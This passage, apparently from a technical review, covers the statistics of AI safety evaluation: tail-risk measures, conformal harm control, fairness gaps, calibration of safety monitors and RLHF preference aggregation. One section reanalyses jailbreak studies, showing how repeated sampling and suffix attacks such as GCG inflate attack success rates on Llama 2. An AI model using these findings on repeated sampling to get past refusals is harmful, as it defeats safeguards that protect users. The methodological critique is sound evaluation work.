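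The same limit applies to the other measures at this level. A sample of 10,000 prompts would contain, on average, about 0.007 outcomes worse than the median worst outcome among a million uses. The sample is also too small to estimate the expected worst outcome, since it doesn't provide even one observation of the worst outcome among a million uses. Evaluators can learn more by sampling severe cases more often or by fitting a curve to the tail, but both need assumptions or information beyond a simple random sample.

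### SHARP, a comparison based on expected shortfall

Using a less extreme tail avoids much of this difficulty. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compares eleven language models mainly by ES over the worst 5% of 901 socially sensitive prompts, or about 45 prompts per model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 rated every answer for bias, fairness, ethics and factual reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the eleven, so they rated their own answers too. The method converts the ratings into four numbers h between 0 and 1, and the harm score is the sum of −log(1 − h + 0.000001) over the four.

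The table shows six of the models. The intervals come from resampling the prompts.

| Model | Mean harm score | ES, worst 5% | 95% interval for ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1.31–2.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3.15–3.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 3.30–4.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 4.07–4.94 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 | 5.28–6.88 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 6.89–10.17 |

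With 901 prompts, Abhishek and colleagues could distinguish 44 of the 55 pairs of models by ES at this level. Their results only weakly support their claim that averages hide important differences in the tail, because ranking all eleven models by mean instead of ES changes the order of just one pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two models the paper gives as an example of a reversal, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek, rank seventh and eighth on both measures in its table, and the interval for their difference in ES includes zero.

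The harm scale is a bigger problem. Abhishek and colleagues describe the scores as only "ordinally meaningful": a higher score indicates more harm, but the distances between scores have no fixed meaning. ES depends on those distances because it averages the scores. They also report ES on a scale from 0 to 1 that keeps all answers in the same order, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B swap ranks on that scale, though the difference between them was within the margin of error on the main scale. Such a change of scale would not affect which answer falls at a given quantile, or the share of answers worse than a fixed reference answer.

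Even the constant 0.000001 affects the scores. Raising one of the four numbers from 0.99 to 1 on a single tail prompt adds 9.2 to that prompt's harm score and about 0.2 to the model's ES.

For an auditor to check the comparison, the developer or evaluator would have to publish the 95% quantile beside each ES. SHARP's tables give the mean and ES but not the quantile, so an auditor can't apply the joint score or the ridge backtest to the published figures. The auditor would also need a way to draw fresh prompts from the same source. SHARP uses a fixed, curated set, so rerunning it would show whether the results can be reproduced but not whether they hold for other prompts. The auditor would also need the same judges with the same instructions. Leaving out either the Claude or the Gemini judge changed the order of three of the 55 pairs, while leaving out the GPT judge changed none.

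### Guaranteeing a bound

A developer may care more about keeping the ES below a limit than about its exact value. An upper bound is easier to establish, because Rockafellar and Uryasev's A(v), the mean of v + max(Y − v, 0)/s, is never below the ES for any v. If an evaluator fixes v in advance and shows that A(v) is below the limit, the ES is below it too. The bound is still valid if v is poorly chosen, but it may be well above the ES.

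Conformal methods also adjust the system until a bound holds. They use labelled cases to set a filter, without assuming a particular distribution of harm. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) generate several answers to each prompt and discard those that an automatic scorer rates above a cut-off. They estimate ES at each cut-off from prompts with human ratings and add a margin for sampling error. They then choose the loosest cut-off at which this total, and the total at every stricter cut-off, stays within the limit. The bound remains valid even if the scorer disagrees badly with the human ratings, but the filter then rejects more answers and takes more computation to run.

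The test used 10,000 prompts with answers from Llama 2 7B. A toxicity classifier replaced the human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it served as the automatic scorer. The method kept ES below each target on prompts set aside for testing. The main version's 95% guarantee holds only in the limit as the sample grows. Two alternatives have guarantees at any sample size, but they were more cautious and rejected more answers. All of these guarantees may fail if the prompts in use differ from those in the sample. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) also extends conformal control to ES, but it requires losses that change in only one direction as the filter tightens and cases whose order carries no information.

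A bound of this kind gives little information about how harmful the model is. A system that meets a limit of 0.3 may have an ES close to 0.3 or far below it, down to zero if it refuses every request.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) handles changing prompts by updating the cut-off after every round. The controller keeps a running estimate v of the VaR and calculates v + max(y − v, 0)/s from the latest harm y. It tightens the filter when the result is above the limit and loosens it when the result is below. The guarantee covers the outcomes that actually occurred, even if an adversary chose the prompts, and the permitted excess over the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds.

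In a test with Llama 3.2-3B, the target was an ES of 0.1 over the worst 15% of rounds, on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. The controller stayed close to the target even when the researchers made toxic answers more common over time. A fixed cut-off based on 1,000 earlier samples was much stricter than necessary. The proven guarantee is far looser than the test result. With the constants in the proof, it allows an ES of about 0.26 after 10,000 rounds.

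## Ratios, fairness gaps and calibration error

The measures of worst-case harm summarize one harm score per case. Many other safety metrics are ratios or differences of two quantities. Such a metric can be hard to estimate or score even when each quantity is easy to estimate and score on its own.

### Two ways to average a ratio

Suppose every answer from a model contains one harmful sentence, and half of the answers are 100 words long and half are 900. Answers average 500 words, so the model produces 2 harmful sentences per thousand words. Averaging the rates of the individual answers instead gives 5.6, because the short answers have 10 harmful sentences per thousand words and the long ones have 1.1.

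The first number is a ratio of expectations, E[r(Y)]/E[s(Y)], and the second is an expectation of a ratio, E[r(Y)/s(Y)]. Both are elicitable, but they need different penalties. "The rate of harmful sentences" could mean either number, so if an auditor asks only for that, a forecaster can be exactly right about one and wrong by a factor of almost three about the other.

An auditor can also run an absolute backtest on a ratio of expectations, because Gneiting gives it the identification function V(x, y) = x·s(y) − r(y). For the rate of harmful sentences per word, V is the forecast rate times the number of words, minus the number of harmful sentences. A forecast of 2 per thousand words implies 2,000 harmful sentences in a million words, and the auditor compares that with the actual count.

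The two numbers differ more in how they can be estimated. Averaging each answer's rate gives an unbiased estimate of the second number at any sample size. The first generally has no unbiased estimator from a fixed number of answers, because it is not a polynomial in the share of prompts from each source. The natural estimate of the first number, total harmful sentences divided by total words, averages 5.6 per thousand words in samples of one answer, 3.8 in samples of two and 2.01 in samples of 100.

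### Precision, the F-measure and the risk ratio

A monitor flags answers that it classifies as failures. Its precision is the share of flagged answers that are failures. If D is 1 for a flagged answer and 0 otherwise, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, precision is E[DZ]/E[D]. An auditor can score a forecast x of the precision by computing the squared error (x − Z)² for each flagged answer and ignoring the rest.

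Precision depends heavily on how common failures are. A monitor that flags 90% of failures and 1% of harmless answers has a precision of 91% when one answer in ten is a failure, but only 8% when one in a thousand is. Precision measured on a test set full of failures is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect in ordinary use.

Recall is the share of failures that the monitor flags, and the F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The F-measure equals 2E[DZ]/E[D + Z], which is another ratio of expectations. It is elicitable because the penalty (D + Z)x² − 4xDZ is lowest on average when x is the true F-measure. But if people review only the flagged answers, the data determine precision but not recall or the F-measure. Recall and the F-measure can be estimated if people also review a random sample of unflagged answers.

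Averaging F-measures across categories gives a different number from calculating one F-measure on the pooled cases. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 failures in one category with 10 false alarms, and 1 of 2 in another with 9 false alarms. The F-measures are 0.90 and 0.17, which average 0.53, while the pooled F-measure is 0.86. An auditor who wants the average can score each category's F-measure separately.

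In an uplift trial, the risk ratio is the rate at which participants with access to an AI model complete a dangerous task, divided by the rate for participants without access. If 30% of those with access and 10% of those without it succeed, the risk ratio is 3. It is elicitable when researchers assign participants to the two groups at random in known proportions, because it is then a ratio of two expectations over all participants.

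The ratio of assisted to unassisted success rates is harder to estimate than the difference between them. The ratio contains 1/p, where p is the unassisted success rate, so it has no unbiased estimator for any fixed number of participants. With 20 unassisted participants and a true rate of 10%, there is a 12% chance that none succeeds, which puts a zero in the denominator of the estimated ratio. The difference has an unbiased estimator and involves no division.

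Researchers can summarize a trial with several tasks by averaging the tasks' risk ratios or by taking the ratio of the average success rates. Suppose assistance raises the success rate from 1% to 2% on one task and from 50% to 60% on another. The average of the risk ratios is 1.6, but the ratio of the average success rates is 1.22. Averaging the risk ratios gives equal weight to the doubling on the harder task, although that task has far fewer successes.

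### When attack success rates are comparable

Studies use different denominators for attack success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually count goals, such as getting a guide to building a phishing website, rather than attacks. If an attacker makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and succeeds once at half of the goals, the success rate is 1% per attempt and 50% per goal.

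Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of rates is meaningful when the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. To define the quantity, a study has to specify what counts as success, which distribution the goals come from, and what resources the attacker has.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a failure of the first condition is a study that compared two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which varies the settings used to sample answers, and 31% for an older method called GCG, which adds an optimized string of text to the request. The new method picked the most harmful-looking of 392 answers to each request, while GCG got a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would succeed at least once in 392 answers 98% of the time. When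 Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on Llama 2 models, the success rate per answer stayed near 20% under almost all settings.

They also tried repeating requests without a jailbreak. An earlier study had reported that Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 31% of 160 unaltered requests when asked once, and that the best of 17 jailbreak methods raised this to 88% with about 50 attempts. When they asked the unaltered requests 50 times at a high sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied, the model complied with 83%. The judges were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but much of the jailbreak's apparent benefit may have come from the extra attempts.

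The second condition can fail because some requests are not clearly harmful. The same 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly anyone would call harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with only one in ten of the requests in the political activities category would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

It can also fail because of the judge. If the true success rate is α, the average reported rate is

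TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and FPR is the share of unsuccessful attacks that it mislabels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. More prompts would only estimate the wrong numbers more precisely.

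An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for them by subtracting FPR from the reported rate and dividing the result by TPR − FPR, which gives 50% for both systems. This requires checking the judge separately on each system, which few studies do. One study found that its judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error on other models.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that many took their success criteria from earlier datasets or judge prompts without stating them. When it applied eight evaluators to identical outputs, the choice of evaluator and cut-off changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and two attacks, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

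### The gap between two groups

If a known, fixed share a of cases comes from group A and the rest from group B, then group A's failure rate minus group B's is the expected value of Z·w. Here Z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and w is 1/a for cases from group A and −1/(1 − a) for cases from group B. Because the gap is a mean, squared error can score estimates of it, and the sample average of Z·w is an unbiased estimate.

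This no longer holds if the group shares can vary. In the example below, each population has a gap of 20 percentage points, but their equal mixture has a gap of 39.

| Population | Share in group A | Failure rate, A | Failure rate, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Second | 10% | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Equal mixture | 30% | 73% | 34% | 39 points |

Most of the mixture's group A users come from the first population, where failures are common for everyone, and most of its group B users come from the second. The mixture's gap therefore differs from the gap that the two populations share, so the level sets of the gap are not convex. This means that the gap is not elicitable and has no identification function. If a developer publishes only the gap for a changing user base, an auditor cannot score it on single cases.

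Reporting both group rates solves the problem. Each is a failure rate within one group, so the auditor can apply squared error to each group's cases separately and add the results. As with other joint scores, a forecaster with a more accurate gap can still get a worse score. If the true rates are 12% and 8%, a forecast of 17% and 13% gets the 4-point gap exactly right but scores worse than a forecast of 11% and 9%, which has a gap of 2 points.

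An evaluator can also set each group's share of the sample. If the evaluator draws one case from each group and subtracts one outcome from the other, the difference equals the gap on average, whatever the groups' shares of ordinary traffic. This is easy in a laboratory test, where the evaluator assigns each simulated user to a group.

### Absolute gaps and largest gaps

Many audits report the absolute gap, |p_A − p_B|, which doesn't show which group does worse. It isn't elicitable even with fixed shares, because two populations with gaps of 20 and −20 points have the same absolute gap, but a mixture of them can have none. It also has no unbiased estimator, because it has a corner at zero. If both groups have a true failure rate of 10% and the evaluator tests 100 cases from each, the measured absolute gap averages about 3.4 points.

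The signed gap avoids both problems when the shares are fixed, and anyone can take its absolute value afterwards. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses a signed measure to audit the largest disparity among several groups because the sign shows the direction of the disparity. Earlier work used absolute differences.

The bias grows with the number of groups. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 cases from each of 20 groups, all with a true failure rate of 10%. The difference between the highest and lowest observed rates averages about 11 points, although the true difference is zero. With 1,000 cases per group, the average is still about 3.5 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes roughly 12,600 cases per group.

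Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this kind of bias affects all the summaries of group disparities they found in research papers and software. These include the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates, and the average distance from the mean rate. The bias is larger when groups are small. In the Adult income dataset, a common benchmark for fairness research, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band have only one.

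Lum and colleagues recommend the variance of the group rates because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average of the groups' squared standard errors. In the example with 20 groups of 100, the true variance is zero and the observed variance averages 0.0009, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For a group with an observed rate r from n cases, r(1 − r)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the squared standard error. Subtracting the average of these estimates from the observed variance removes the bias, provided every group has at least two cases. The corrected figure is sometimes negative because it averages zero when the groups are identical.

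Confidence intervals need a further correction. Evaluators often calculate them by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times and recalculating the metric each time. Each resample adds a second round of sampling noise, so in the example the variance in a typical resample is about 0.0018. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator accounts for both rounds. On the Adult data, the usual estimators showed statistically significant disparities between groups that were no longer significant after the correction.

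Neither the variance nor the largest gap is elicitable by itself, and both require correct estimates of every group's rate. If a developer publishes the rates and sample sizes for all 20 groups, an auditor can score each rate and calculate any of these summaries.

### Gaps when nobody recorded the groups

The methods so far require knowing each user's group. Chat services may not know this, and US law bars lenders from asking about race for most loans other than mortgages. Auditors then often use census data to predict race from a person's surname and address. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

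An auditor may have one dataset with outcomes and addresses and another with addresses and groups. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that such data generally do not determine the fairness gap, because neither dataset shows how groups and outcomes are related among people at the same address. The data determine the gap only if almost every address (or value of whatever else the datasets share) perfectly predicts either the group or the outcome, or if the auditor adds an assumption.

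The data do put bounds on each group's failure rate and on the gap between them. Suppose half of all users live in a postcode where 90% belong to group A and 12% of cases fail, and half live in one where 10% belong to group A and 8% of cases fail. In the first postcode, group A's failures could make up anywhere from 2% of all cases, if every group B case fails, to 12%, if none does. In the second, they could make up anywhere from 0% to 8%. Across both postcodes, group A's failure rate is therefore between 2% and 20%, group B's is between 0% and 18%, and the gap (A minus B) is between −16 and +20 percentage points.

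Many auditors would assume that group and failure are unrelated within each postcode, which gives a single estimate of 3.2 points, but they cannot confirm that assumption from the data. Better predictors of group are more useful because they can show which group fares worse without it. If group A made up 99% of the first postcode and 1% of the second, the gap would have to be between 2 and 6 points, so group A would fare worse.

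Kallus and colleagues found both situations in real data. They compared approval rates by race in 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county and income to predict race. Mortgage records include race, so they could also calculate the true gap. The bounds always contained it but were always too wide to rule out a gap of zero. They also studied an algorithm for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. Genetic variants in the patients' records predict both race and the right dose, and the bounds were narrow enough to show that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended one less often for Asian patients than for others.

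Later work examines the errors that arise when auditors ignore these limits. If an auditor assigns each person to a predicted group and 20% of each predicted group belongs to the other, true rates of 12% and 8% appear as 11.2% and 8.8%, so the gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds a similar problem in regressions, where the estimated effect for one race is a weighted mixture of the effects for several. Auditors can instead count each person partly towards each group, according to the predicted probabilities. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives the bias of this approach for several measures, including false positive rates, when the probabilities are inaccurate. It also gives a bound on the bias that auditors can sometimes estimate from their data.

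*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) instead calculates every joint distribution that fits the separate datasets, and can do so even when the datasets disagree about the quantities they share. If labels are missing for only some people, *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that readers need a baseline showing how much the audit's results would vary even if no labels were missing. Without one, they can't tell whether the missing labels changed the audit's recommendation.

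### Calibration error

Some monitors give each answer a probability of failure instead of a flag. Such a monitor is calibrated if, for every v, the answers it gives probability v fail at rate v. If p(v) is the true failure rate among those answers, the calibration error is the average of |v − p(v)| over all answers. For example, if a monitor gives 5% to half the answers and 15% to the other half, and the true rates are 7% and 13%, its calibration error is 2 points. *The Scope of Multicalibration* (Noarov and Roth, 2023) uses the average of (v − p(v))² instead, which is 0.0004 here.

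A monitor may never give the same probability twice, so evaluators usually sort the forecasts into bins and compare each bin's average forecast with its observed failure rate. Averaging can hide errors. Suppose a monitor gives 2% to half the answers in a bin and 8% to the rest, but every answer has a 5% chance of failure. Each forecast is wrong by 3 points, yet the average forecast is 5%, the same as the bin's expected failure rate.

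Less miscalibration averages out within narrower bins, but each bin has fewer answers, so sampling noise makes the error look larger. Suppose a perfectly calibrated monitor gives every answer a probability very close to 10%, and an evaluator tests 1,000 answers. The measured calibration error averages 2.4 percentage points with 10 bins of 100 answers, and 7.0 points with 100 bins of 10. Two developers with equally good monitors could report very different calibration errors because they chose different bins.

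The squared calibration error can be corrected in the same way as the variance of group rates. For a bin with n answers and an observed failure rate r, subtracting r(1 − r)/(n − 1) from the squared difference between forecast and failure rate removes the bias due to noise, as long as the bin has at least two answers. The absolute version has a corner wherever the forecast equals the failure rate, so no such correction makes it unbiased. Correcting for noise does not recover errors that cancel within a bin. A developer can avoid such errors by rounding the monitor's output to a few fixed values and treating the rounded values as the forecasts, so that each bin contains only one forecast value.

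Calibration error, like the absolute gap, is not elicitable. If a monitor assigns every answer a 10% chance of failure, and the true failure rate is 15% on one source of prompts and 5% on another, its calibration error is 5 points on each source but zero on an equal mixture of the two. The developer could instead report the failure rate at each forecast value, which an auditor can score.

The same example shows that a monitor can have a low calibration error without being able to distinguish dangerous answers from harmless ones. A monitor that predicts the overall failure rate for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it gives them all the same score.

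### Calibration within every group

In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement called multicalibration, under which forecasts must be calibrated within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. If two equally large groups have failure rates of 12% and 8%, a monitor that forecasts 10% for everyone is calibrated overall but not multicalibrated. Within each chosen group, the average multicalibrated forecast equals the true failure rate, so the differences between these averages equal the true gaps between groups.

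Researchers extended calibration from means to quantiles, but the extension failed for variance. Noarov and Roth found the general reason by showing that, for continuous functionals and under mild technical conditions, calibration makes sense exactly when the functional is elicitable. Calibration "makes sense" here if a forecaster who knows the true value for every case would always count as calibrated.

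Their proof uses convex level sets. Checking calibration means pooling all the cases that received the same forecast and calculating the functional for the pool. If every forecast in the pool is right, the pool is a mixture of distributions that share one value, and the mixture also has that value whenever the level sets are convex. The level sets of variance are not convex, so cases that each have zero variance can form a pool with positive variance, and the perfect forecaster then fails the check. Expected shortfall has the same problem, but Noarov and Roth prove that forecasts of it can be multicalibrated jointly with forecasts of value at risk.

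They also give an algorithm for producing multicalibrated forecasts of any elicitable functional that has a suitably smooth identification function. It finds the group and forecast value where the average of the identification function, weighted by the number of cases, is furthest from zero. It then moves those forecasts to whichever value on a fixed grid brings the average closest to zero, and repeats. In the example above, it would move group A's forecasts from 10% to 12% and group B's to 8%. Each step lowers the expected value of a consistent penalty, which cannot fall forever, so the algorithm eventually stops.

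The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For failure rates, a grid of 10,000 values ensures a root-mean-square calibration error of at most 2 points over all users, but the bound rises to 20 points for a group with 1% of the users. Both bounds assume that the algorithm is given the true failure rates, and working from a sample adds further error.

Noarov and Roth's second algorithm makes forecasts one at a time and works even if an adversary chooses the cases. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025) extends that setting from group membership to more general features of a case.

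### Fairness penalties change the best forecast

Developers sometimes try to shrink a fairness gap by adding a penalty for unfairness to a model's training loss. Finocchiaro (2023) asks in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* when adding the penalty changes what the loss elicits. The total loss is (1 − λ) times the average loss per person plus λ times the penalty, where λ is between 0 and 1.

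For example, suppose two users from different groups have a 30% and a 60% chance of a failure, and an operator must decide whether to turn on a safeguard for each. The loss is 1 for each user the operator gets wrong, either by turning the safeguard on when there is no failure or by leaving it off when there is one. The fairness penalty is 1 if only one user gets the safeguard.

| Who gets the safeguard | Expected loss, no penalty | Expected loss, λ = 0.2 |
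|---|---|---|
| Neither user | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Only the 30% user | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Only the 60% user | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Both users | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Without the penalty, the best decision is to protect only the user who is more likely than not to experience a failure. Adding the penalty makes it best to protect neither user, which closes the gap in treatment by removing the safeguard from the user at greater risk.

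Finocchiaro proves that, under mild conditions, adding a penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged for all possible probabilities only if the penalty alone favours those same decisions or favours no decision over another. Penalties on differences in treatment rates or false positive rates fail this condition. A penalty for miscalibration and one that gives extra weight to the average loss in small groups both meet it, because neither compares one group's average with another's. These two penalties can still help when a model is too simple to make the best decision for everyone.

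A penalty that could change decisions doesn't always change them. Finocchiaro trained simple models on German lending data, in which 73% of older applicants and 58% of applicants under 25 had good outcomes. Both shares are above half, so the best decision is the same for an average member of either group, and the penalties did not significantly change the fairness measures at any weight.

Forecasts of failure rates are more sensitive because they can change by any amount. Suppose a developer trains a forecaster with squared error plus a penalty for the absolute difference between two groups' forecasts. If the groups are equally large and their true failure rates are 12% and 8%, a penalty weight of just 2% makes 10% the best-scoring forecast for both under this objective. The forecasts then show no gap, although the failure rates differ by 4 percentage points. An auditor can detect this by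 scoring each group's forecast without the fairness penalty.

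## Aggregates of human preferences

Developers train chat models on people's choices between answers, and public leaderboards use such choices to rank models. Because people disagree about which answers are better, both uses need a summary of what a population prefers. Such summaries include the preference share from the running example, the Borda score, average utility and the majority winner. People's choices determine some of these but not others.

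### From choices to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score, and then trains the chat model to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to its original behaviour.

The fit usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the probability that a person picks a is

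σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The developer chooses the rewards that minimize the logarithmic score over all recorded choices.

The formula gives each answer the same reward for everyone. If people's tastes differ, the fit still returns rewards, but it is less clear what they measure. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the choices of a mixed population need not follow the formula even if each person's choices do.

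### Preference shares and Borda scores

An evaluator can estimate, score and backtest a preference share or a Borda score in the same way as a failure rate. The Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer to an alternative drawn at random from a stated source. To estimate it, the evaluator shows randomly chosen people the answer beside random alternatives from that source and counts how often they prefer the answer.

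Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, given unlimited data and a separate reward for each answer, a reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. At the best fit, a slight change in r(a) cannot lower the penalty, so the formula must predict as many wins for a as it gets. The Borda score of a therefore equals the average of σ(r(a) − r(z)), the predicted chance that a beats z, over the alternatives z. This average rises with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

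The ranking depends on which alternatives people see, and more data would not change that. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half of users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. If the third answer makes up 2% of the alternatives and the other two are equally common, the second answer has the highest Borda score. If the third answer makes up 4%, the first answer has the highest score.

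Shirali and colleagues also estimated Borda scores for the response options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136. For chat models, the alternatives often come from a model that produces many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that the number of paraphrases can then affect the rewards, even though extra paraphrases add almost no information about what people want.

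Mixing labels collected under different instructions has a similar effect to mixing labels from different people. In a dataset from Anthropic, some labels record which answer was more helpful, and others record which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on these labels and tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. The model trained only on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 4% of pairs, compared with 25% for the model trained on both kinds of label.

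### Why choices do not determine average utility

A person's utility for an answer is how much they value it, on a numerical scale comparable between people. Suppose two thirds of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the remaining third value A at 0 and B at either 10 or 1.

| Minority's utility for B | Share choosing A | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
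| 10 | 67% | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If people choose without error, they make the same choices in both cases, but B is better on average in the first case and A in the second. Collecting more choices between A and B cannot show which case is true.

Average utility is a mean, so it would be elicitable if people reported their utilities accurately. The problem is that the data are comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons, even with unlimited data. They describe an assistant for college applicants whose users mostly have high incomes. Most users slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to avoid the subject, which greatly harms the few who need the information.

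A reward model can also give its highest score to an answer that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third value the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The rest value the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the lowest average utility, 1 against 1.33 for each of the others, but it has the highest Borda score because two thirds of users prefer it to the long one and two thirds prefer it to the short one.

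Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree if people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer and independently between answers, under a mild condition on the distribution. These assumptions are plausible when disagreement is random, but not when one answer divides people much more than another.

### Does noise in the choices reveal strength of preference?

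One reply is that real people make errors, and fewer when they care more. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes each person, someone who values B at 10 and A at 0 picks B almost every time, while someone who values B at 1 picks it only 73% of the time. In the example above, A then gets 49% of choices when the minority values B at 10 and 58% when it values B at 1, so the answer with the higher average utility wins in both cases.

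Single choices from anonymous people don't always reveal which option is better on average, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator*. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B by 1 and 30% prefer B to A by 10. On average, B is better by 2.3, but A still gets 51.2% of the choices. Making the minority's preference stronger would hardly change this share, because they already pick B almost every time. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.047 would also choose A 51.2% of the time, so the choices can't distinguish the two populations.

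This happens because the curve σ flattens out. If the probability of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with the utility gap, the preference share would determine the average gap. Aouad and colleagues show that when the reward is linear in an answer's features and feature differences are normally distributed, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities, with each person weighted by the average variance of their choices. A choice made with 50% probability has a variance of 0.25, and one made with 99% probability has a variance of about 0.01, so people with strong preferences count least.

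There is also evidence that noise is a poor measure of strength. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that people would almost always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The formula would treat these two improvements as equally important. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, they asked people how much they would pay to get one answer instead of the other. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This comparison favours the first model, since it was trained on the quantity being predicted. The amounts were also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay them. Still, the result suggests that the amounts contain information missing from the choices.

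Noise can also vary for reasons unrelated to utility. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that if some prompts are harder to judge than others, choices reveal only the utility gap divided by the noise. A share of 88% could mean a gap of 2 with ordinary noise or a gap of 10 with five times the noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the more consistent half of annotators rated content 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency in that study was therefore related to people's opinions, so treating it as indifference could bias the result.

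An assumption about how tastes vary can replace information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Aouad and colleagues prove that if individual utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the answer with the higher average utility wins a majority. Their method fits rewards to match the majority's choice in each pair. In a simulation with AI personas modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the true average ranking from 12% of pairs to 8%, although the simulation did not impose symmetry. But choices between one pair of answers cannot confirm symmetry. Of the two populations that choose A 51.2% of the time, only the one in which everyone agrees is symmetric.

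### What information about annotators adds

Recording which choices came from the same person helps distinguish such populations. Suppose each person chooses between A and B twice, independently. In the population where everyone slightly prefers A, 26% of people pick A both times, compared with 37% in the divided population. But if people remember and repeat their first choice, the second choice adds no information.

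Shirali and colleagues study methods that train the chat model directly on choices, without a separate reward model. These methods also rank answers by Borda score. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, and then correct the training loss for that variation. The correction is approximate, so it brings the result closer to the average-utility ranking but doesn't guarantee a match.

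Shirali and colleagues construct a loss that does converge to the right answer if every type of user gives one choice on every pair, the types are equally common, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree. For each type, the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to that type's utility gap. Multiplying these odds across types gives the odds that a unanimous choice is for A, which equal e raised to the sum of the gaps.

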